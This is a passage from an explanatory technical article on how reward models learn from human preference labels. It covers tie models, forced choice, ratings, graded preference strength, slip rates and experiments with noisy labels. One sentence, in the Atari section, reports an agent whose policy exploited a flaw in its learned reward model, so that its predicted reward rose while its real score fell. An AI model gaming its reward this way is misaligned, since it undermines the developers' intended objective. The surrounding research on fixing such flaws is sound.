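and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. When $\alpha = 0$, the model is Bradley-Terry again.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce. The odds of choosing A over B should depend only on the worth of A and B, so they should stay at $e^{R_A}$ to $e^{R_B}$ when "equal" becomes a possible answer. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule, while Davidson's, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note, keeps it. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of choosing a winner:

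$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{R_A}e^{R_B}}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{R_A}e^{R_B}}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{R_A}e^{R_B}}}.$$

Here $A \sim B$ stands for a tie, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equally good behaviours tie half the time in either model. With those settings, the models predict:

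| Gap | Model | A better | Equal | B better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
| 5 | Rao-Kupper | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 5 | Davidson | 0.854 | 0.140 | 0.006 |

At a gap of 1, the odds of A over B are 2.7 to 1 in Davidson's model, as in Bradley-Terry, and about 4.4 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's. The two models differ most in how often they predict ties at large gaps. At a gap of 5, Davidson's model still predicts a tie in one comparison out of seven. That is hard to explain by a just-noticeable difference, but evaluators who use "equal" carelessly could produce it. Real data may fit neither model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applied both to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots, and found that they needed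 further adaptation.

### When evaluators have to choose

Many preference datasets contain no ties, either because evaluators had to pick a winner or because developers removed the close pairs. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", then treated the top two grades as the same and discarded the rest.

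Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what a forced choice does to the learned rewards if evaluators follow Rao and Kupper's model and toss a coin whenever they would have said "equal". Take the gap of 1 from the table. The evaluator picks A in 0.475 of cases because she sees that it is better, and in half of the 0.415 tied cases by luck, which makes 0.683 in all. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers gives a gap of 0.77, because $\sigma(0.77)$ is about 0.683. In general, the learned gap is

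$$\hat{d} = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

With $\theta = 3$, very small gaps shrink by a quarter and a gap of 5 shrinks by a tenth. The order of the behaviours doesn't change, but a policy that trades a small improvement in one respect against a large one in another will give the small one too little weight.

Recording ties as (0.5, 0.5) doesn't remove this bias. The average label is still 0.475 plus half of 0.415, so the Bradley-Terry model learns the same gap of 0.77. Only a tie model corrects it. The half-and-half label does remove the noise from the coin tosses. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider a pair where 80% of people would prefer A. If every evaluator must choose, the label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and its variance is 0.16. If evaluators instead answer "A" with probability 0.6 and "equal" with probability 0.4, the average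 label is still 0.8, but the variance drops to 0.06. They prove that answers on a finer scale with the same average leave a reward model less room to fit noise.

In the simulations, allowing ties instead of forcing a choice raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 80.2% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the dataset used for training, the difference was only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

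A person who feels no difference between two answers might still do slightly better than a coin toss, in which case a forced choice records information that a tie loses. But even correct labels for tiny differences can make the trained policy worse. Chen and colleagues took pairs of machine translations with almost the same score on an automatic quality measure, labelled the higher-scoring one as the winner, and added these pairs to the training data for direct preference optimisation. The policies became worse on that same measure. A similar test with summaries also gave worse results. When they labelled the close pairs as ties and used either tie model, the loss in quality disappeared.

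Liu, Pan and colleagues nevertheless consider tie models unnecessary for reward learning. They argue that a football forecaster needs the probability of a draw, but a reward model only has to capture the direction of preferences, and $\theta$ is one more number to tune. They define the target as the share of people who prefer A and assume that labels average out to that share. On this definition, the half-and-half label has no bias. Liu, Ge and Zhu instead define the target as an underlying gap that evaluators can detect only above a threshold. The right definition depends on what the reward is supposed to measure, so labels alone can't settle the question.

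### Comparing clips or scoring them

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people compare more consistently than they score. They also tested whether comparisons have an advantage when the scores contain no human error. A program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. A true score contains more information than a comparison, since the scores of two clips also determine which clip is better.

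On the robot tasks, comparisons nevertheless worked much better. Christiano and colleagues think this is because reward sizes vary a great deal, which makes exact prediction difficult. Under squared error, being 10% wrong about a clip worth 1,000 adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as being 10% wrong about a clip worth 10, so a few extreme clips can dominate training. With comparisons, the gradient of the loss with respect to a clip's predicted reward never exceeds 1 in size. In the Atari tests, which reduced each reward essentially to its sign, the two methods performed differently, but neither was consistently better across games.

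White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a coarser score. Their evaluators watch one clip at a time and put it in a class such as "bad" or "good". The reward model sets the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many clips as the evaluator put there. A strict evaluator and a generous one can then produce similar rewards if they order the clips similarly.

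Twenty people with no experience of the tasks tried rating and comparing for 30 minutes each, in random order. On average, they gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. The policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging, although they said they liked the two methods equally.

This is real counter-evidence, but it is limited. Only six or seven people worked on each task, and some results varied widely between them. Ratings show the clearest advantage when White and colleagues look only at the three best participants per task, or at a single run by one of the researchers. Each comparison also involves two clips, so participants got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14).

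The study used only two classes, "bad" and "good". In a separate test on one of the tasks, a researcher's ratings worked better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. More classes might therefore have helped the participants too, but would have made each rating harder to give.

With ratings, an evaluator can report that both clips are bad, which comparisons don't allow. But ratings don't distinguish between clips in the same class. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to find roughly the right behaviour quickly, then refining it with comparisons. They also warn that the classes can become very uneven and that tired evaluators may change their standards.

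*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) continues this work with a different training method. The method ranks clips by predicted reward and minimises the squared difference between those ranks and the human ratings. It therefore treats a set of ratings as a ranking with many ties.

### From a ranking to pairs, and from order to size

An evaluator who ranks four replies as A, B, C, D has answered six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Each of $k$ replies forms a pair with the $k-1$ others, and counting every pair once gives $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. If she ranks two replies as equal, the label for that pair is (0.5, 0.5). Ranking also saves a lot of reading, since an evaluator who judged the 36 pairs from nine replies separately would read 72 replies instead of nine.

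However, the 36 labels carry less information than 36 separate judgements, because the eight that compare neighbours in the ranking imply all the others. One mistake can also make several labels wrong. An evaluator who ranks the best of four replies last gets three of the six pairs wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They avoided this by using all the pairs from one ranking in the same training step.

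The learned gap between two rewards depends on how consistently evaluators prefer one option to the other, but their choices determine its size only if they sometimes disagree or change their minds. If they choose A over B every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap fits best. The learned gap then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values.

Comparisons of clips can also show the sizes of rewards if a clip's reward is the sum of its parts. Suppose an evaluator who never errs prefers a clip in which the agent collects one gem to a clip with three coins, but prefers four coins to one gem. A gem must then be worth between three and four coins, and more comparisons can narrow the range. In the tests of Christiano and colleagues, the size of the reward mattered for learning the robot tasks, and the simulated evaluator gave only error-free comparisons.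 Policies trained with 1,400 of these comparisons did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward.

When a whole reply gets a single reward, the reward model can't compare sums of parts in this way. For text, the size of the gap between two replies' rewards therefore depends much more on how often evaluators disagree, unless they can say directly how strong their preference is.

### Slightly better, much better

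Some datasets do ask for strength. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, evaluators choose among seven levels, from -3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three earlier ways of using such answers, all of which adjust the Bradley-Terry loss:

- A margin subtracts a fixed number from the gap before computing the loss, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A strong preference then needs a wider gap to reach the same loss.
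- A scaling factor multiplies the loss by up to 3, so that a strong preference pulls harder.
- A soft label replaces the 1 in the label with a probability such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65. These four values correspond to gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

In each case, somebody has to pick the numbers by hand. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose defining the numbers in the instructions, for instance by telling evaluators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this reply. That makes the soft label less arbitrary, but the evaluator now has to predict other people's opinions as well as form her own.

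Afsharrad and colleagues learn the numbers from the labels instead. They divide the line of possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each answer, with six thresholds between them. As in Rao and Kupper's model, the evaluator perceives the gap with some random error and gives the answer whose interval it falls into. For an answer with lower threshold $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and upper threshold $\zeta_{\text{high}}$,

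$$P(\text{answer}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - d).$$

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and the true gap is 1. The evaluator then answers "equal" with probability 0.20, "slightly better" with 0.24, "better" with 0.20 and "significantly better" with 0.18. The three "worse" answers have a combined probability of 0.18. With only three answers and thresholds at $\pm\alpha$, the formula becomes Rao and Kupper's tie model. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extended the Bradley-Terry model to strengths of preference, with ties as a special case, before the idea was used in language models.

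Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It needs a penalty on large thresholds, because once every gap lies in the right interval, scaling up all rewards and thresholds together lowers the loss further, and without the penalty they would grow forever. Afsharrad and colleagues tried separate thresholds for the "better" and "worse" sides, and also thresholds that mirror each other around zero, which usually worked better.

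They trained reward models from three language models on each of the two NVIDIA datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The mirrored version beat all three hand-set methods in 7 of the 12 comparisons. This is a respectable result, but the advantage is less consistent than they claim.

The method predicted the strength of a preference better than the hand-set methods did. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The researchers also added thresholds to reward models already trained with the hand-set methods, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%.

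When the model scored the worse reply higher on RewardBench, the average gap between the two scores was also smaller, at 0.5 compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Some of this difference may come from the penalty on thresholds, which can keep all the rewards small, even for pairs the model ranks correctly. A fairer measure would compare a model's gap on pairs it ranks wrongly with its typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly.

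Evaluators can choose the middle level of the scale, 0, either when two replies are approximately equal or when they are unsure. If an evaluator can't tell which of two doses is safe, she can answer 0, and training treats that answer as evidence that the two replies deserve nearly the same reward.

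## What random errors do to the learned reward

Suppose evaluators choose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons. They may find the two close and only lean towards A. They may be sure that A is better but press the wrong key one time in five. Or 80 of them may care about speed, which favours A, and 20 about posture, which favours B. The labels are the same in all three cases, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward gap of 1.39 between A and B. Each case affects the learned reward differently, though papers on preference learning tend to call all three noise.

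### Hesitation, slips and different standards

The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that evaluators will waver between close options, and the fit relies on this wavering to estimate how much the options differ in reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model differed from a faultless evaluator's answer. Reward models trained on these labels followed the same scaling trend as models trained on faultless labels, only slightly less closely. The paper suggests that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

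An evaluator can make a slip however clear the choice is, for example by mixing up left and right or when they stop paying attention. *B-Pref* includes a simulated evaluator that makes only slips, sometimes selecting the wrong option.

An evaluator whose standard differs from the reference reward can disagree with it on every pair of a certain kind without making a mistake by her own standard. The contractors who preferred the Ant robot upright, for example, were wrong only by the standard of the hand-written reward. Such errors are systematic, and the formulas below don't cover them.

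The table shows how often an evaluator who hesitates as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would choose the worse behaviour, with and without slips.

| Gap between the rewards | Hesitation only | With 5% slips | With 20% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6% | 20% |

On close pairs, slips are hard to notice among the hesitations. On clear pairs, they account for nearly all the errors.

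### How slips change the observed preferences

Let $p$ be the probability that an evaluator prefers A when she doesn't slip, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that a slip reverses her answer. If she never hesitated and judged by the reference reward, $\varepsilon$ would simply be the share of wrong labels. A label for A can come about in two ways: she prefers A and doesn't slip, or she prefers B and does. The observed probability is therefore

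$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds its theory of noisy labels on this formula. With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A gets 74 votes out of 100, 72 from evaluators who prefer it and 2 from evaluators who meant to choose B.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

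Errors shrink the majority, but most labels still favour the better behaviour as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. At exactly one half, the two behaviours in every pair are preferred equally often, so the labels contain no information. Above one half, most labels favour the worse behaviour.

The formula assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions. An evaluator who tends to click on the left will slip more often when the better clip is on the right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that two unequal rates have the same effect on the training loss as a single rate, their weighted average. If the evaluator is wrong 30% of the time with the better clip on the right and 10% with it on the left, and a program shuffles the sides, her overall rate is 20%. The proof uses the fact that swapping both the clips and the label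 describes the same judgement. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, similarly finds that when a policy learns from comparisons without a reward model, a preference for one position makes the updates more erratic but doesn't change their average direction, provided the order of presentation doesn't depend on what the agent did.

### What slips cost in labels

If each vote for A counts as +1 and each vote for B as -1, A's average lead per vote is $2p-1$ without slips. Slips reduce this lead to $(1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)$, but, as Yu points out, they don't reduce the random scatter of the individual votes. Over $n$ votes, the total lead grows in proportion to $n$ and the scatter to $\sqrt{n}$, so the developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels for the lead to stand out as clearly as it would without slips.

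| Slips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, compared with none | 1.2 times | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

If 60% of evaluators prefer A in a pair, the expected lead reaches twice the scatter after 96 labels without slips and after 274 with 20% slips. If 90% prefer A, the same slip rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about 6, because votes without slips scatter so little. That number still rises only from 2 or 3 to about 13.

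Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the same factor applies to training a whole policy. They study direct preference optimisation with a loss corrected for slips, and show that the error in the policy's parameters is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. Keeping this bound fixed while $\varepsilon$ rises again requires $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times the labels. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every pair has the same slip rate and that the developer knows it. It also needs a simple kind of policy, in which only the weights on a fixed set of features change, and a starting model whose texts vary enough in those features. The correction carries over to reward models. For neural networks in general, however, the bound includes a term that more labels don't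 remove.

The factor also helps to interpret reports of very noisy data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. If the flagged labels in SHP were all random errors, the factor would be about 500, and 10,000 labels would be as informative as about 20 clean ones.

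Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from SHP. It agreed with a stronger reward model on 78% of test pairs from a different dataset. A model trained on the equivalent of 20 labels could hardly do that, so most of the flagged labels can't be independent errors. Many are probably close calls, or correct labels that the tool flagged by mistake.

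### The order survives, but the sizes change

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit turns the observed probability $q$ into a gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Since slips change $q$, they also change the gap.

| Evaluators who prefer A | True gap | Fitted with 5% slips | 10% slips | 20% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.11 | 1.35 |

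Random errors shrink small reward gaps to roughly $1-2\varepsilon$ of their true size. Large gaps shrink much more, because even a flawless behaviour can't win more than $1-\varepsilon$ of the votes. With a 20% error rate ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), no learned gap can exceed $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

Slips can change the policy's choices because they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If every gap shrank by the same factor, little would change. An agent that maximises reward makes the same choice whether two behaviours are worth 2 and 1 or 1 and 0.5. A language model trained with a penalty for drifting from its starting point would stay closer to that point, since its best policy depends on the reward divided by the penalty's weight $\beta$, but the developer could lower $\beta$ to compensate.

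A household robot might have a true reward of 2.20 for picking up broken glass and 0.41 for straightening a cushion, so 90% of evaluators would prefer a clip of the first to a clip where nothing happens, and 60% would prefer a clip of the second. If the robot has time either to pick up the glass or to straighten five cushions, it should pick up the glass, because the five cushions are worth only 2.03. But if 20% of the evaluators' answers are accidentally reversed, the fitted rewards fall to 1.05 for the glass and 0.24 for each cushion, making the five cushions worth 1.21. A robot trained on these rewards would straighten the cushions instead, even though the majority of evaluators still preferred the better clip in each comparison.

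The example assumes that a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for the events in it, and that evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model apart from their slips. It also assumes that the slip rate is the same for every pair, that there are enough labels for the observed shares to settle at $q$, and that every comparison is between a clip of one action and a clip in which nothing happens.

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If evaluators also compared the glass with the five cushions directly, 54% would prefer the glass, and slips would reduce the observed share to 52.5%. No pair of rewards can match all three observed shares, so the fitted rewards only approximate them. If the three comparisons are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 1.06 for the glass and 0.19 for a cushion. Five cushions are then worth 0.97, so the glass again has the higher reward.

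Pukdee and colleagues work out which compromise the fit makes. The fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In tests on artificial preferences that no reward could match exactly, the learned reward approached the predicted compromise as the data grew. But with 131,072 labels, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for preferences that a reward could match.

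The same reversal can happen with text, where each reply has a single reward. Take a chain of six replies, each preferred to the one before by 60% of evaluators, and a seventh that evaluators compare only with the first and prefer 90% of the time. The seventh reply has a true reward of 2.20, higher than the sixth's 2.03. With 20% slips, the fitted reward for the seventh is 1.05, lower than the sixth's 1.21. The guarantee that slips preserve the order therefore applies to pairs that evaluators compare directly, and it can fail for behaviours linked only through comparisons with others.

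In experiments, too, label errors shrink the gaps between rewards before they change the order. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with a share of the labels swapped at random. The average gap between preferred and rejected replies halved with 16% of the labels swapped in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% swapped in a model with 2 billion. With 10% swapped, the share of pairs ranked correctly dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checks only this accuracy would probably miss the change. The formula predicts that small gaps halve at 25% and large ones earlier, so the larger model did better than predicted. Wu suggests that its capacity made it more robust. The formula also assumes an exact fit to unlimited labels, which neither model had.

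### An allowance for slips

Christiano and colleagues built slips into their reward model's probability formula. They assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, on the grounds that people's chance of error doesn't fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. Half of all random answers happen to be right, so this amounts to 5% slips:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(R_A - R_B) + 0.05.$$

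This is the flip formula with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the reward model's probability in place of $p$. If 5% of labels are slips, the better option in a pair with a true gap of 2.20 gets 86% of the votes. The ordinary fit estimates this gap as 1.82, but the fit with the allowance gives 2.20 because its formula accounts for the votes lost to slips. For the household robot, an allowance of 20% slips would restore the rewards of 2.20 and 0.41, and the robot would pick up the glass.

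The allowance also limits the damage a single label can do. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead by 5 and the evaluator chooses B. In the ordinary fit, this label narrows the gap with a force of 0.99, almost the maximum. With the allowance, the force is only 0.11, because a slip is now the most likely explanation for the choice. At a gap of 1, the two forces are 0.73 and 0.61, so votes on close pairs still count for nearly as much as before. The disadvantage is that if the evaluator is right and the reward model is wrong, the allowance makes a large mistake slower to correct.

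The formula's error allowance also has to be about the right size. If evaluators make errors 20% of the time and the formula allows for 5%, the learned rewards are 1.19 for the glass and 0.27 for a cushion. Five cushions are then worth 1.34, more than the glass, so the robot still leaves the glass. If evaluators make errors 5% of the time and the formula allows for 10%, the learned reward is off in the other direction, and the glass is worth 2.94. When evaluators agree on a pair more often than the allowance permits, no finite difference in reward is large enough to fit their rankings.

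Christiano and colleagues list the allowance among the changes they found helpful in early experiments. They published tests of the method with other parts removed, but none without the allowance, so the paper doesn't show how much it contributed.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise losses of this form because the average loss on noisy labels differs from the average loss on clean ones, even with the right slip rate. With unlimited labels, the loss is still lowest at the true rewards, so their objection matters mainly when labels are limited. Their corrected loss is meant to remove the difference.

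A developer could in principle estimate a constant slip rate from the labels, because slips stop the fitted Bradley-Terry gaps from adding up as the true gaps do. Suppose A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C. With 20% slips, the fitted gaps are 0.57 each, which sum to 1.14, but comparing A and C directly gives 0.99. The difference is small, and it would take roughly 2,400 labels on each of the three pairs for it to be twice its standard error.

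Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that when the error rate varies from case to case, it generally can't be worked out from noisy answers alone. They use a small set of trusted answers to estimate it. Their method is designed for feedback on single replies, such as likes, but comparisons raise the same problem.

### Where the theory stops

The formulas describe averages over many labels, while a typical dataset has one or a few labels per pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that two behaviours keep their true order as long as the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. The closest pairs are therefore the first to be misordered. In a test with 16 artificial items, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. Reward models then learned the order more accurately, especially for the closest pairs, though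 the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. Slips narrow the gaps instead. A 20% slip rate makes a small gap 40% smaller, while the scatter of the labels stays about the same.

The argument about cost also assumes that correct labels outvote wrong ones. When each pair has only one label, this can happen only if the reward model treats similar pairs alike. A large neural network can instead fit every label separately, including the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues write the expected training loss for an example $x$ as

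$$(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{noise}},$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the chance that its label is wrong, $L_{\text{clean}}$ the loss on the correct label and $L_{\text{noise}}$ the loss on a wrong one. They conclude that ordinary training forces the model to memorise errors. The equation doesn't show this by itself, because when $\rho(x)$ is below one half, the correct label still has the greater weight. Memorising happens when a flexible model trains for too long on too few labels. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues, which overfitted after one pass through shuffled pairs, shows how quickly that can happen. How many extra labels make up for slips thus depends on the network and on when training stops, neither of which appears in the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

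Random errors don't necessarily produce a random reward. When Wu swapped half of the labels, they no longer contained any information about which reply was better, but the smaller model's scores still correlated with the length of the reply. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

Finally, real error rates differ between pairs. People rarely mistake a fall for a clean step, but they often confuse two similar steps. For this case, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a result on noisy labels that Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry published in 2017. It concerns symmetric losses, for which the loss under the label "A" and the loss under the label "B" always add up to the same constant $C$. If the loss under the correct label is $L$, the expected loss with error rate $\varepsilon$ is

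$$(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon(C - L) = (1-2\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon C.$$

Errors only change the pair's weight in the expected loss and add a constant. A reward that orders every pair correctly still has the lowest expected loss, even if error rates differ between pairs, provided each rate is below one half. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property, because its losses for the two possible rankings of a pair don't add up to a constant. They total 1.39 when the reward gap is 0 and 5.01 when it is 5. Muslimani and colleagues point out that cross-entropy comes with no such guarantee. Their own guarantee holds only if some reward the model can represent orders every pair correctly, and only in the limit where the loss counts wrongly ordered pairs and ignores the size of the gaps. It therefore covers only the order of the rewards.

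Errors concentrated on close pairs can do much less harm than the same number of independent errors. Yu shows that clear comparisons keep almost their full weight when errors are concentrated on close pairs. In his experiments, the method collapsed with independent errors at a rate of 25%, but the same share of errors near ties barely affected it.

Wu seems to have found the opposite. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed the smaller model's preferred reply in 40% of cases, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. But he reversed every label in the chosen group, so the error rate there was 100% and the model was consistently trained on the wrong order for those pairs. Yu's proof requires every error rate to stay below one half. This difference explains why reversing the close pairs did so much damage, but not why reversing the clearest pairs, at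 the same error rate, did less.

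## How much error experiments have tolerated

In theory, a developer needs 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% slip rate, and 100 times as many at 45%. These figures don't measure how much worse the trained policy gets, because the developer may already have more labels than training requires. To measure the effect on the policy, researchers have mostly added mistakes to a simulated evaluator's answers and repeated the training at several error rates. A few have also counted how often real evaluators contradicted a game's score.

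### Atari games and simulated robots

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with recordings of an expert playing nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings. Contractors then compared 1.7-second clips of the agent's play. On the full schedule, they gave 6,800 labels per game, about nine hours' work.

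The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10% of the pairs. To test the effect of such errors, Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated evaluator mislabel pairs on purpose. Error rates of 5 to 10% had only a minor effect on the final score in most games, but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player rarely scores.

Agents trained on the contractors' labels did clearly worse than agents trained on error-free simulated labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, but mistakes explain only part of the gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, the evaluator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive. Such labels are mistakes only when judged by the score. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they counted mistakes, so their 5 to 10% may include some of these labels. The contractors also answered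 in batches about every six hours, while the simulated evaluator answered after each round of training, roughly 12 times as often. The test with deliberate errors is therefore better evidence about mistakes than this gap.

Errors also made training less stable. In some runs, particularly those with noisy labels, the agent's score fell for a while even as its predicted reward rose, which meant the policy was exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Evaluators could repair such flaws because they kept seeing new behaviour.

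Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, studied T-REX, a method without that safeguard. T-REX starts from a few recordings of mediocre behaviour, ranked from worst to best. It cuts the recordings into clips and, in each pair of clips, labels the one from the higher-ranked recording as better. Some labels are wrong even if the ranking is perfect, because a good recording can contain bad moments. T-REX trains the reward model on these labels once, then trains the policy on the fixed reward.

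In Hopper, the task with the one-legged robot, Brown and colleagues ranked nine recordings, which form 36 pairs. They swapped neighbouring recordings at random and counted how many pairs ended up in the wrong order. The method was relatively robust until about 15% of the pairs (five or six of the 36) were wrong, and got worse gradually after that.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read a short description of the game and then compare 12 recordings two at a time. They collected six answers per pair and kept the most common one. They dropped a pair if answers tied for most common or if the most common answer was "not sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs per game. The table compares agents trained on the crowd's labels with agents trained on the correct ranking.

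| Game | Pairs the crowd got wrong | Best recording | Agent, correct ranking | Agent, crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 15% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 20% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 20% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 22% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Qbert | 24% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 37% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 41% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

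The paper's main text gives the crowd's accuracy as 63 to 88%, but its appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro. The agent beat the best recording in five of the eight games with the crowd's labels and in seven with the correct ranking. The crowd's errors therefore seem to be why it fell short in Pong and Enduro, while in Hero it fell short even with the correct ranking.

A higher error rate did not always do more damage in these games. The agent's Beam Rider score did not fall with 37% of the pairs ranked wrongly, while its Pong result went from a narrow defeat to a heavy one with 20% ranked wrongly. Some of this may be luck, because each score comes from the best of three training runs. The Qbert scores are also weak evidence of a good reward model. With the correct ranking, the agent learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the pyramid repeatedly, a trick that appears in none of the recordings,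 and its reward model predicted the game's score poorly.

Brown and colleagues also tried doing without evaluators. They took recordings of an agent that was still learning and ranked them by date, assuming that later attempts are usually better. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the resulting policies covered about the same distance as policies trained on the correct ranking. On Hopper, they did slightly better with one of three sets of recordings and about 30% worse with the other two.

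### Testing one fault at a time

Two years later, Lee and colleagues tested several human faults separately on the same tasks. Their simulated evaluators in *B-Pref* all follow one formula. For clips of $H$ steps with true rewards $r_t$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^A - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^B\right]\right).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely the answers follow the rewards. At $\beta = 0$ the program picks either clip with equal probability, and at very large values it always picks the clip with the higher total reward. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 gives less weight to the early part of the clip. After choosing, the program reverses its answer with probability $\varepsilon$. It can also skip a pair or rate the two clips as equal. Each faulty evaluator differs from the faultless one, called Oracle, in a single setting.

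| Evaluator | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ | always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | hesitates as the Bradley-Terry model predicts |
| Mistake | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | reverses one answer in ten |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | gives the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight |
| Skip | threshold of 10% | skips a pair if both clips earn too little |
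| Equal | threshold of 10% | calls a pair equal if the totals are close |

The 10% is a share of the current policy's average reward in a clip of that length. As the policy improves, the Skip evaluator requires a higher reward before it will judge a clip, and the Equal evaluator requires a larger difference in reward to prefer one clip over the other.

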